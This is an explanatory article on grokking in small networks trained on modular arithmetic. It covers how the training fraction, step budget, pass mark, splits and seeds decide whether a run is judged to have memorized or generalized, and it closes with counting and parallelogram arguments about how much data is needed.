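# How the train-test split decides whether a modular-arithmetic network appears to memorize or to generalize

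## The task, the table and the split

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a twelve-hour clock, where 11 + 2 = 1. In machine learning, it is a standard small task for studying generalization, a trained system's ability to answer correctly on examples outside its training set. Researchers train a neural network on some of the possible sums, test it on the others, and report whether it memorized or generalized. This verdict is based on the network's accuracy on the held-out sums, so it can depend on which sums were held out and how many.

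The task is popular because of grokking, an effect that a team at OpenAI described and named in 2022. A network gets all its training sums right early on but does little better than guessing on the rest for a long time. Then, with no change in the training procedure, it starts getting those right too. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) call modular addition the fruit fly of grokking because the networks are small enough that researchers can train thousands of them and look at every weight.

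### A table with holes

The modulus, p, is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. With p = 5, the numbers are 0 to 4, and we subtract 5 from any sum of 5 or more, so 3 + 4 = 2. The two numbers being added are called operands. Each has five possible values, so an operation table of 25 cells covers all of addition mod 5. Cell (a, b), in row a and column b, holds the answer to a + b. Here is that table with ten answers missing.

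| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | ? | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | ? | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | ? | ? | 2 | ? |

The fifteen filled cells are the training set and the ten question marks are the held-out cells. The training fraction, f, is the share of all cells that go into training, here 15/25 or 60%. A table for modulus p has p² cells, so for a fixed f the number of training examples grows as p².

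In a random split, researchers draw the training cells uniformly from the whole table, regardless of operand or answer, and hold out the rest. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on 30% of the 12,769 cells in the table for p = 113, or about 3,830, and tested on the remaining 8,939. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% for training, or 1,882 of the 9,409 cells at p = 97. Some studies constrain the draw. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) balances its 30/70 split by answer, also at p = 97, so that all 97 answers have about the same number of training cells. A plain random draw would give each answer about 29 of its 97 cells on average, with some answers getting more and others fewer.

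Testing on all the remaining cells means that held-out accuracy for a given run has no sampling error, which is true of few other learning tasks. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes another advantage of this task, which is that under a random split the training and test inputs come from the same distribution and the training set is only missing some entries of a finite table. A network's failure on the held-out cells therefore cannot be due to a difference in distribution.

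### The 2022 experiments

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on tables like the one above, but 97 by 97. It covered addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials mod 97, and also used tables for combining permutations of five objects.

The researchers found the effect by accident. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many example sums a model needs before it can add any two numbers. Their models memorized the examples and failed on new ones until the two left some runs going for days instead of hours. Alethea Power, who led the team, gives a slightly different account in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), in which a colleague went on vacation and forgot to stop a run. The effect's name, "grokking,"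 comes from science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein's verb "grok," which means to understand something so completely that you become part of it.

The network was a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 adjustable weights, excluding those that represent the symbols. Each equation was entered as five tokens: the left operand, the operation, the right operand, the equals sign and the answer. Only the answer counted towards loss and accuracy. For each run, the researchers randomly chose a fraction of all the equations for training and used the rest for held-out testing, which they called validation.

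Every number was an abstract symbol. The token for 12 had no digits and no built-in position between 11 and 13, so the network could learn about 12 only from the equations containing it. *Exploring Grokking* (Hu, Zhou and Yu, 2024) gives an example in which 1, 2, 3, + and = have the index numbers 130, 131, 132, 3 and 10. The input "1 + 2 =" is then encoded as 130, 3, 131, 10, and the correct output is 132. The indices only identify the tokens, and their numerical order plays no part in the computation.

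Some operations that look different to a person are therefore the same task for the network, as Power and colleagues point out. For example, the four nonzero numbers mod 5 are all powers of 2, since 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 3. Multiplying powers means adding their exponents, which wrap around at 4, so the multiplication table for these numbers is the addition table mod 4 with the symbols renamed. In the same way, multiplication of nonzero numbers mod 97 is addition mod 96.

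The run that made the effect famous used division mod 97, with half of the cells for training. Division by zero has no answer, so that table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps (updates of the weights). Held-out accuracy barely rose until about 100,000 steps and was near-perfect only at close to a million. The researchers wanted this run to show how late generalization can begin, so they raised the step budget from their usual 100,000 to a million and left out weight decay. Weight decay is a standard technique that keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and in their other experiments it helped generalization more than anything else they tried. The usual budget would have ended the run at about the point where held-out accuracy started to rise.

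Delays this long are not typical. Nanda and colleagues, who did use weight decay, saw their networks generalize after around 10,000 passes through the training set. The basic design is still in use, though. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats modular division with a random 50% split at ten different primes.

Power and colleagues described the task as filling in the blanks of a table, "much like solving a Sudoku puzzle". An addition table does follow one of Sudoku's rules, since every answer occurs exactly once in each row and once in each column. In the small table above, row 0 lacks only a 3 and row 3 lacks only a 4. Filling those two in leaves column 3 with a single gap, which must be a 4. A reader can complete all ten missing cells this way without doing any addition.

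### Two ways to encode the operands

A network computes with lists of numbers, so each symbol has to be converted into a list. This usually starts with a one-hot vector, which has p entries, all 0 except for a 1 in the symbol's position. With p = 5, the number 3 is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying a weight matrix by this vector selects the column that is the symbol's embedding, the list of adjustable numbers that represents it inside the network. Published experiments differ in whether the left and right operands use the same columns.

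With a shared embedding, 3 has the same list of numbers wherever it appears. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues uses a shared embedding and adds a second learned vector that marks the position, so 1 + 4 and 4 + 1 remain different inputs. Simpler networks often drop the position vector and add the two embeddings together, which makes 1 + 4 and 4 + 1 the same input. Pearce and colleagues do this in a network for p = 67 with only 24 neurons. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) does it too, and notes that the addition builds the commutative law into the input. A network of this type that has stored 1 + 4 = 0 will also get 4 + 1 right, even if it has learned nothing else about addition.

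The alternative is to give each slot its own weights. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, stacks the two one-hot vectors into a single vector of length 2p, and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, still use this form. If e_a and e_b are the one-hot vectors of the operands, the first layer computes

U e_a + V e_b,

where U holds the weights for the left slot and V those for the right. The summed version is the special case U = V. When U and V are separate, nothing in the input connects 3 on the left with 3 on the right. The training example 3 + 4 produces a gradient for the left-hand weights of 3 and none for the right-hand weights of 3, so the network has to arrive at the sameness of the two from the data.

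*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares networks that all start from one shared embedding and then add the two operand vectors, concatenate them, or pass them through a transformer's attention layer. Concatenation is an intermediate case because it keeps the order of the operands while still giving each symbol a single embedding.

Both common encodings leave out the numerical order of the symbols, which partly explains why accuracy jumps late in training. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) compares several encodings at p = 113. One-hot inputs produced the long delay and sudden rise of grokking. With binary inputs, which carry information about order, held-out performance on modular addition improved continuously. Binary inputs did not help with modular multiplication, where numerical order is of little use.

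### A stored list or a rule

The verdict on a network is a choice between two pictures of what training has produced. In the first, the network has stored a list of answers for the training cells and has no basis for answering any other cell. In the second, it has learned a general rule that computes the sum of any two operands. Zhao works through a case mod 5 with three training cells, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. The list and the rule both reproduce all three, but for 2 + 4 the list has no entry and the rule gives 1.

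Memorization and generalization can both give perfect accuracy on the training cells, so training accuracy can't distinguish them. Gromov points out that a p by p table can be filled with answers in p^(p²) ways. Once the training cells are fixed, each held-out cell can still take any of p values. For the small table above, that leaves 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, tables that match all fifteen training cells, and only one of them is addition. At p = 113, with 30% of the cells used for training, the number of matching tables has more than 18,000 digits.

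Real networks do use this freedom. Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations, so that no simple rule covered them. Every run still reached 100% training accuracy, and the number of wrong answers hardly affected how long that took. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures how long this kind of memorization takes by training networks on tables with random answers, which they can learn only by storing each answer.

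Only the held-out cells can show whether a network has learned the rule or just stored the training answers. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) represents the stored list as an explicit predictor, which outputs the right answer on training cells and zero for every answer elsewhere. On a held-out cell, all 113 answers therefore tie. Always breaking the tie in favour of the same answer gets about one cell in 113 right, or 0.9%, which is around 79 of the 8,939 held-out cells. A network that has the rule gets all of them right, so a score near either extreme is easy to interpret. For the polynomial x³ + xy² + y, for example, Power and colleagues found no generalization within their step budget at any training fraction up to 95%, and concluded that the networks had in effect just memorized.

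The same reasoning applies outside modular arithmetic, though it can need more care there. In *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026) test ordinary language models on the 81 sums of two digits from 1 to 9, of which they hold out 24. They reason that a model that only memorized will do well on the sums it has seen and badly on the others. But a language model has already learned some arithmetic, which helps it with a rule such as "the sum plus 18". So they pair each rule with a control whose answers follow no rule, and use the control's score on the held-out sums to measure what chance and memory can achieve. The small networks in the modular experiments start from random weights, with no prior arithmetic, so 1/p is a natural baseline for a network that has only memorized a list of answers.

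The 1/p baseline applies only to a network that stores a bare list of its training answers. A network could store that list and also treat a + b and b + a alike, in which case it would score above 1/p on a random split but still be unable to add. The step-by-step elimination that completes the small table would score 100% on the held-out cells, although it is neither a stored list nor addition.

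## How the training fraction, the step budget and the pass mark set the verdict

A trained network usually scores close to chance or close to 100% on the held-out cells, and the result depends heavily on how many cells it trained on. Changing only the training fraction can produce a run that stays near chance, a run that groks, or a run in which held-out accuracy rises almost together with training accuracy.

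### The training fraction

Hu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on different fractions of the addition table mod 97. With 15% of the table, held-out accuracy was still close to zero when the run ended after 25,000 passes. With 30%, the network got all its training sums right after about 200 steps, but held-out accuracy rose sharply only around step 6,000 and reached 100% at step 9,100. With 45%, training and held-out accuracy rose along similar curves, with a visible delay between them.

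Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found the same sequence at p = 113, also in a one-layer transformer. With 1,000 or 1,500 training cells (8% or 12% of the table), the network memorized them but stayed below 50% accuracy on the test cells. With 2,000 cells (16%), it memorized them within 500 steps and reached 100% test accuracy at about step 3,500. With larger training sets, reaching that accuracy took only about 500 steps, roughly as long as memorizing. The paper calls these three regimes data insufficiency, sufficiency and surplus. It defines the critical data size as the smallest number of examples with which a network fits the training set and reaches a given test accuracy. The definition sets no step limit, although every measured value comes from a run of finite length.

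The threshold also depends on the set-up. Hu and colleagues ran Power and colleagues' published code on the same sums mod 97, and held-out accuracy began to grow only at a training fraction of around 40%, whereas a set-up with a simpler encoding generalized completely at 30%. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to the encoding. The published code takes its index numbers from one large dictionary that also includes permutations and operation signs. The simpler encoding supplies only the two operands and the modulus, and the network chooses among 97 answers. But the published code also trains a two-layer network on small batches, while the simpler set-up trains one layer on the whole training set at once, so the encoding may explain only part of the gap.

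Some researchers choose the training fraction for the outcome it produces. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trains on 20% of the table because larger fractions remove the delay it studies. The choice is sensible for that purpose, but it means the study's failure rates come from networks trained at a fraction where generalizing is slow.

### The step budget

Power and colleagues measured how many more steps a network needs to generalize as its training set shrinks. They used the 120-by-120 table for combining permutations of five objects, which has 14,400 cells. When they trained on around 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data (144 cells) raised the median number of steps to 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%. Over five points, that compounds to between five and eight times as many steps. The time to fit the training set tended to fall as the data shrank,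 staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Over a range of training fractions, final held-out accuracy stayed at 100%, but the network took longer to reach it with less data.

Because the number of steps needed to generalize grows this fast as the training fraction shrinks, any fixed step budget creates a cut-off that looks like a minimum amount of data. For this curve, Power and colleagues raised their usual budget fivefold, to 500,000 steps. If each percentage point of data removed increases the steps needed by 40 to 50%, that change should lower the smallest passing training fraction by four or five points, so a reported minimum fraction applies only to the budget used.

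For the same reason, "memorized" often means only that a network had not generalized when the run stopped. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* labels a run "did not grok" if it fails to reach 99% test accuracy within the step budget. The study trained its two-layer network five times, each with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights. Three runs reached 99% between steps 22,000 and 34,000, a fourth reached it at step 212,000, and the fifth had not reached it when the 400,000-step budget ran out. With a budget of 100,000 steps, the study would have counted two failures instead of one.

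The label can also cover a network that has neither memorized nor generalized. None of the study's five four-layer networks passed in the same experiment, and the study suggests that a memorizing solution had become too entrenched. Yet it lists no step at which any of the five reached 99% training accuracy, and its later discussion of the same settings attributes the failure to weight decay too strong for the network to memorize at all.

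*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a slow run mistaken for a failed one. The weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures their overall size. In ordinary training with weight decay, the norm grows while the network memorizes and then shrinks, and held-out accuracy rises once the norm has fallen to a certain value. The researchers trained networks on 40% of the table for p = 59 and, after memorization, rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of the value at which accuracy normally starts to rise.

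With the norm at 1.3 times its usual value and the lowest learning rate, none of 16 runs had passed 90% held-out accuracy by step 20,000. The group had earlier used a 20,000-step budget and concluded that a high norm prevents generalization. With 30,000 steps, at least 12 of the 16 passed. In a further experiment with 160,000 steps, all the runs at this norm passed, the slowest in under 47,000. The median number of steps needed to pass was 1,492 at 0.85 times the usual norm, 4,077 at the usual norm, 13,426 at 1.15 times and 27,925 at 1.3 times. Up to 1.25 times the usual norm, this number grows close to exponentially with the norm, and a short budget can end before the high-norm runs pass.

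### Telling slow from never

A run that ends below the pass mark may be generalizing slowly or not at all. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats such a run as censored, the term survival statistics uses for a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. Of 17,360 runs, 13,407 generalized after a delay, 3,583 generalized without one, and 370 remained unresolved. The study's average learning times exclude the unresolved runs.

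A longer run can show that the step budget was too short, but only if the network generalizes. Where a longer run would take too much compute, a trend across several settings can show whether the budget was long enough. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* varied the weight decay of a four-layer network, with a budget of 400,000 steps and three seeds per setting. The last column below is the delay multiplied by the weight decay.

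| Weight decay | Seeds that passed | Mean delay in steps | Delay × weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The product is nearly constant. It is lowest in the fourth row, where the mean could include only seeds that generalized within the step budget. If the pattern continues, a weight decay of 0.00001 would need a delay of about two million steps, so a run of 400,000 steps could not have shown whether those networks would generalize. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) supports the extrapolation. In its runs on addition mod 17, the time to reach 90% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. Whether a step budget is long enough therefore depends on both settings.

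In simpler models, a proof can show what would happen in a longer run. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, study ridge regression, which fits a linear function under weight decay. They prove that the model overfits early, generalizes poorly for a long time, and eventually reaches a generalization error arbitrarily close to zero. They also bound the delay in terms of the training settings. Their proof is for linear models, but in their experiments the bounds also captured the behaviour of nonlinear networks.

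To show that a run will never generalize, researchers need evidence of something that stops it. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that rounding error can stop runs trained without weight decay. A network produces a raw score for each answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. Once the network has fitted its training cells, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all the scores, which changes none of its answers. Eventually the correct answer's exponential is so much larger than the others that rounding drops them from the sum. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, for example, adding anything smaller than about a ten-millionth to 1 gives 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the correct answer no longer contributes any gradient.

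With 40% of the table for p = 113 and no weight decay, the rounding errors stopped learning before held-out accuracy had left chance, so more steps would not have helped. When Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially, the network generalized from the same 40%, still without weight decay. With larger training sets, held-out accuracy began to rise before the rounding errors stopped it, and it rose further when the softmax used 64-bit numbers. The conclusion that a network will never generalize therefore applies to a given loss function and number format, and changing either can reverse it.

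A different test takes a network that already generalizes and continues training it on a smaller set. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which such networks stopped generalizing, an effect known as ungrokking. If training on a small set makes a network lose the general rule, training another network on that set for longer is unlikely to teach it the rule.

### What counts as passing

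Researchers also have to decide what held-out accuracy a run must reach, and when, to count as grokked. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) uses one of the most lenient rules, counting a run as grokked if its held-out accuracy ever reaches 70%.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, use one of the strictest pass marks. They record accuracy every 25 steps and look at windows of 40 consecutive records, or about 1,000 steps. Within a window, mean held-out accuracy must exceed 98% with a standard deviation below 2 percentage points, and accuracy on the full training set must exceed 99.5%. A run therefore fails if its held-out accuracy only spikes briefly or first reaches 98% in the last few hundred of its 40,000 steps. A run can stop early only if it has passed, it has trained for at least 5,000 more steps, and its internal representations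 have stopped changing. To map outcomes by training fraction and weight decay, the researchers label each seed as no memorization, memorization only, grokking or instant generalization. Each point on the map shows the most common label among its seeds.

| Study | Held-out accuracy required | Measured | Budget | Seeds per condition | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues (timing curve) | 99% | first time reached | 500,000 steps | 7 | new for each run |
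| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* | 99% | first time reached | 400,000–800,000 steps | 3–5 | one for all runs |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 98% | first time reached | up to 5,000 passes | 10 | one per seed |
| Bi and colleagues | above 98% | mean over 40 records | 40,000 steps | 50 | one per condition |
| Truong and colleagues | 90% | first time reached | 30,000 or 160,000 steps | 12–16 | one per seed |
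| Ootani | 70% | best at any time | up to 1,500 passes | usually 10 or more | one per seed |

The same run can pass under one of these rules and fail under another. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* trains a network on 158 of the 289 cells for p = 17 and tests it on the other 131. Training accuracy reached 100% at about step 400, and test accuracy passed 90% at about step 10,500. Test accuracy ended between roughly 96% and 99%, or one to five wrong cells. The run generalized by a 90% standard, but whether it meets a 98% standard depends on one or two cells.

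Small tables make this worse. Ootani's main task is addition mod 10 with 80 of the 100 cells in training, which leaves 20 held-out cells. A pass mark of 70% requires 14 correct cells, and marks of 98% and 99% would both require all 20. Fourteen out of 20 is far above guessing, but a network that had memorized its 80 cells and treated a + b and b + a alike would on average get slightly more than 70% of the held-out cells right without being able to add.

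Low test accuracies also need careful interpretation. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* describes a test accuracy of 19.9% before the jump as near chance, but chance for 97 answers is about 1%. Because this network adds its operand embeddings, it also gets memorized examples right when their operands are swapped.

Sometimes the pass mark determines whether a run that generalizes counts as grokking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* defines the delay as the time between 99% training accuracy and 98% held-out accuracy. The researchers chose the lower held-out figure because some runs stayed just above 98% for many passes, and they did not want to count those as grokking. When they required 99% for both, the typical network size at which grokking appeared to begin fell from 32% below the size their theory predicted to about 51% below it. The ranking of the moduli by starting size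 hardly changed.

The way a study measures training accuracy also matters. The same researchers measured it during training, while dropout randomly switched off parts of the network. On tables with random answers, memorization appeared two to fourteen times faster when accuracy was measured afterwards with dropout off.

The verdict can also depend on whether the pass mark is applied to a run's best accuracy or its final accuracy. Hu and colleagues describe theoretical work on "misgrokking", in which held-out accuracy comes close to perfect and then falls sharply late in training. Such a run would count as generalizing by its best accuracy but not by its final accuracy. A run can also miss the pass mark for reasons unrelated to the rule it was supposed to learn. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) studies a simplified model, not a modular-arithmetic network, in which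 the weight on the useful feature can approach its ideal value while leftover contributions from irrelevant features make the model reach a given test accuracy later or not at all.

The sharp divide between memorizing and generalizing could come from the pass mark itself, since any cut-off can give opposite labels to runs that differ only slightly. Researchers can check this by scoring the same runs at several marks. Ootani used marks of 60%, 70% and 80%. At 70%, the share of runs that grokked was 20%, 27%, 90% and 0% for weight decays of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. At 80%, it was 20%, 17%, 70% and 0%. Rates fell by up to 20 points, but a weight decay of 0.1 was by far the best at both marks and a weight decay of 1 always failed. Truong and colleagues computed the weight norm at which their networks generalize for marks of 80%, 90% and 95%, and got 55.0, 54.6 and 54.2 at p = 59. The norm barely changes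 because accuracy rises so steeply at the transition.

If the verdict on a run stays the same across several pass marks, it doesn't depend on which of them is used. It could still depend on the step budget, the train-test split or the seed, because rescoring the run changes none of these.

### Splits and seeds

Bi and colleagues draw one split for each combination of modulus, fraction and operation, and use it for all 50 seeds. The variation among their runs therefore comes from the initial weights and the course of training. They chose this deliberately, but it means they cannot tell from the 50 seeds whether an unusual selection of training cells has shifted the results for a whole condition. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* uses a single set of training cells for all its addition experiments. Truong and colleagues draw a new split for every seed, so their average does not depend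 on one selection of cells, but they cannot tell how much of the spread comes from the split and how much from the initial weights.

The number of seeds can change a verdict. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* counts a network size as consistently grokking only if every seed shows a delay, so each additional seed is another chance to fail. Using five seeds instead of ten would change the verdict for 76 of 1,736 combinations of modulus and network size. For one network at p = 199, the first five seeds all showed a delay, but only seven of the ten did.

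Many comparisons rest on fewer runs than that. *ILDR* (2026), which proposes an early-warning signal for grokking, tests training fractions of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% with one seed each, citing the computation required, and uses eight seeds only for its main condition. Others run many seeds but analyze only some of the runs. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) starts from 1,000 runs on its first task. Of these, 177 ended with test accuracy of at least 95% and 105 met all of its criteria. The main analysis uses the first 30. Its findings apply to networks that grok cleanly, about a tenth of those trained.

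### Three findings that did not survive more seeds

Ootani's study shows how misleading a single run can be. Ootani took a published language model with only 11,856 parameters and trained it further on modular sums written as text, with moduli up to 10. The model had been briefly pretrained on web text and did no better than chance on standard benchmarks. In early observations, it seemed unable to learn (a·b + c·d) mod 10 at all. Changing the number of processor threads seemed to cut the rate of grokking from 95% to 55%, and running on a graphics processor (GPU) instead of an ordinary processor (CPU) seemed to cut it from 95% to 45%.

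Ootani attributes all three to seeds, but the supposed wall is slightly different. The model failed on that task in all ten seeds, so more seeds alone would not have corrected the conclusion. The same model learned the task almost perfectly once the training set contained 40% of the possible inputs instead of about 8%.

The two hardware effects did disappear with more seeds. A computer rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The number of threads affects only this order. Ootani trained the model on addition mod 10 with 300 seeds, once with one thread and once with four. For each seed, the split, batch order and initial weights were identical in both runs. The model grokked in 74 of the 300 runs with one thread and in 81 with four.

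Although the totals were similar, the verdict changed for 49 seeds, 28 in favour of four threads and 21 against. Best held-out accuracy dropped from 80% to 0% with seed 57 and rose from 25% to 100% with seed 132. A test comparing the number of changes in each direction found no sign of an overall effect (p = 0.39). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates runs from −6.9 to +2.2 percentage points, which is compatible with a small effect but not with a 40-point drop. Every seed gave identical results with 4 and 16 threads, because at this size using more than four threads does not change the order of addition.

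The comparison between CPU and GPU showed the same pattern. With 100 seeds and a higher weight decay, the model grokked 86 times on the CPU and 85 times on the GPU, but 19 seeds flipped, grokking on one device and not the other. As the pass mark varies between 60% and 80%, the number of flips ranges from 45 to 62 out of 300 for threads and from 8 to 23 out of 100 for the device. Ootani found no significant difference in the overall rate between the devices at any of these marks.

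The seed still matters in these experiments. Changing the thread count flipped 16% of verdicts, whereas drawing a new seed would have flipped about 38% at these rates. Changing the device flipped 19%, compared with an expected 25% for a new seed. But a researcher who ran one seed on each device could easily have seen a success on one and a failure on the other, and mistaken the difference for an effect of the hardware. Ootani therefore recommends reporting rates over many seeds, fixing and stating the thread count and device, and comparing conditions seed by seed. With ten seeds, a rate still has a margin of error of 15 to 30 percentage points, and Ootani treats differences below about 30 points as noise.

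Other set-ups are less sensitive to hardware. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* repeated 235 runs on a second type of GPU and got the same classification in 234 of them. In a later sample, the classifications matched in 192 of 200 runs. They record whether a run shows a delay, not whether it generalizes. The held-out sets also contain thousands of cells, compared with 20 in Ootani's, so a few cells cannot move a run across the pass mark.

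## Why too small a training set leaves the network memorizing

Zhu and colleagues' network memorized its 1,000 training cells at p = 113 but got most of the others wrong. A counting argument shows that the 1,000 cells contain enough information to work out the others, at least for a solver that knows what kind of operation to look for.

### What the training cells could determine

Suppose every answer in the table has the form x_a + y_b mod p, with one unknown number x_a for each left operand a and one unknown number y_b for each right operand b. Modular addition is the case x_a = a and y_b = b. Each training cell then gives one equation, and this table for p = 5 has only nine training cells.

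| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | ? | ? |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | ? |
| **3** | ? | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | ? | ? | 2 | 3 |

We can start by setting x₀ = 0. Cell (0, 0) holds 0, so y₀ = 0. Cell (1, 0) holds 1, so x₁ = 1, and cell (1, 1) holds 2, so y₁ = 1. Continuing down the staircase gives all ten unknowns. For example, cell (3, 2) holds 0 and y₂ = 2, so x₃ = −2, which is 3 mod 5. We can now fill in every missing cell by adding its x and y, such as x₀ + y₄ = 0 + 4 = 4 for cell (0, 4). Any starting value gives the same sums. With x₀ = 2, for instance, every x would be 2 higher and every y 2 lower.

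A graph shows when this works. Draw p points on the left for the left operands and p points on the right for the right operands, and let each training cell (a, b) be an edge joining left a to right b. If a path leads from left a to right b, alternately adding and subtracting the answers along it gives the answer for cell (a, b). Writing c(a, b) for that answer, a path through right b′ and left a′ gives

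c(a, b) = c(a, b′) − c(a′, b′) + c(a′, b).

If there is no path, the two operands lie in separate pieces of the graph. We can then add any number t to every x in one piece and subtract t from every y in that piece. The training answers stay the same, but c(a, b) changes by t, so it could be any of the p values. A held-out cell is therefore determined exactly when its two operands lie in the same piece. Removing cell (2, 1) from the table above separates operands 0 and 1 from operands 2, 3 and 4. Twelve cells then have operands in different pieces, and five tables of the assumed form fit the eight remaining training cells.

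Connecting 2p points takes at least 2p − 1 edges, so 2p − 1 well-chosen cells can determine the whole table, but no fewer. At p = 97, that is 193 of 9,409 cells, or about 2%.

A random split needs more, because many of its cells join operands that other cells already connect. The last points to join the rest are usually operands that have no training cell at all. With n random cells, the expected number of such operands, counting left and right separately, is about 2p·e^(−n/p). It falls to about two at n = p ln p, which is 444 cells or 4.7% of the table at p = 97. Only about one random split in six connects the whole graph at 444 cells, but about nine in ten do at 700. Even at 444 cells, an average split leaves about 98% of the held-out cells determined, because each missing operand affects only its own row or column. (A split that deliberately holds out a whole row disconnects the graph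 however many cells remain.)

Published experiments use many more cells than this. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trains on 1,882 cells, nearly ten times 193 and more than four times 444, yet its networks are still slow to generalize. At p = 113, about 98% of random 1,000-cell training sets would determine the entire table.

The number of training cells needed to determine the rest of the table depends on what the solver assumes. If it assumes that the answer is ua + vb + w mod p, with only u, v and w unknown, three cells are enough. If it assumes nothing, no held-out cell is determined. The form x_a + y_b treats the answers as numbers, but the network receives them only as symbols. To allow for this, we can give each answer c its own unknown number z_c, all of them different, so that each training cell gives the equation x_a + y_b = z_c. Three of the 3p unknowns can be fixed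 by choosing a starting value for x, a starting value for y, and an overall scale. For a prime p, 3p − 3 well-chosen cells then determine the rest. At p = 97 that is 288 cells, still only 3% of the table.

A shortage of information therefore can't explain why networks fail at training fractions of 10% or 15%. But the network isn't given the form of the operation, and a vast number of other tables fit the same training cells. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published three main accounts of why training settles on a wrong table, and work from 2025 and 2026 has tested or extended parts of them.

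### Parallelograms

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues traced the data requirement to the geometry of the embeddings. Their main model adds the two operand embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that turns it into an answer. They worked out the theory for ordinary, non-modular addition of the numbers 0 to 9. They count i + j and j + i as one example, so there are 55 examples.

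Suppose the training set contains both 5 + 9 and 6 + 8. The answer is 14 each time, so the decoder has to produce the same output for both. If E_k is the embedding of k, and if the decoder never gives two different inputs the same output, then

E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈.

These four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram. Parallelograms also let the model answer sums that are missing from its training set. Suppose the training set includes 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If other examples have already forced the same parallelogram, the decoder receives the same input for both sums and so answers 14 for 5 + 9.

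Liu and colleagues measure this structure with a representation quality index, which is the number of parallelograms in the embeddings divided by the number the full set of sums allows. Random embeddings score about 0, and embeddings spaced evenly along a line, E_k = u + kv, score 1. The accuracy the researchers predicted from the parallelograms alone agreed well with the accuracy they measured.

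The threshold can be found with linear algebra. Two training examples with the same sum give one linear equation in the embeddings. The null space is the set of all embeddings that satisfy every such equation, and its dimension, n₀, is the number of independent ways the embeddings can still vary in each coordinate. n₀ is at least 2 because shifting or stretching all the embeddings together never violates an equation. If n₀ = 2, the embeddings must lie evenly spaced on a line. If n₀ is greater than 2, some embeddings can move out of this arrangement and still satisfy every equation.

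With ten numbers, reaching n₀ = 2 takes eight independent equations. Ten well-chosen examples can supply them: the five ways of making 8 and the five ways of making 9. E_k + E_(8−k) is then the same for every k, and so is E_k + E_(9−k), so the embeddings of consecutive numbers are evenly spaced along a line. A random training set is less efficient because many of its examples share their sum with few others or none. Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability of a training set forcing the embeddings onto a line rises sharply when it contains about 40% of the examples, or 22 of the 55. In models trained for up to 10,000 steps, the number of steps needed to reach an index of 0.95 also changed sharply at about 40%.

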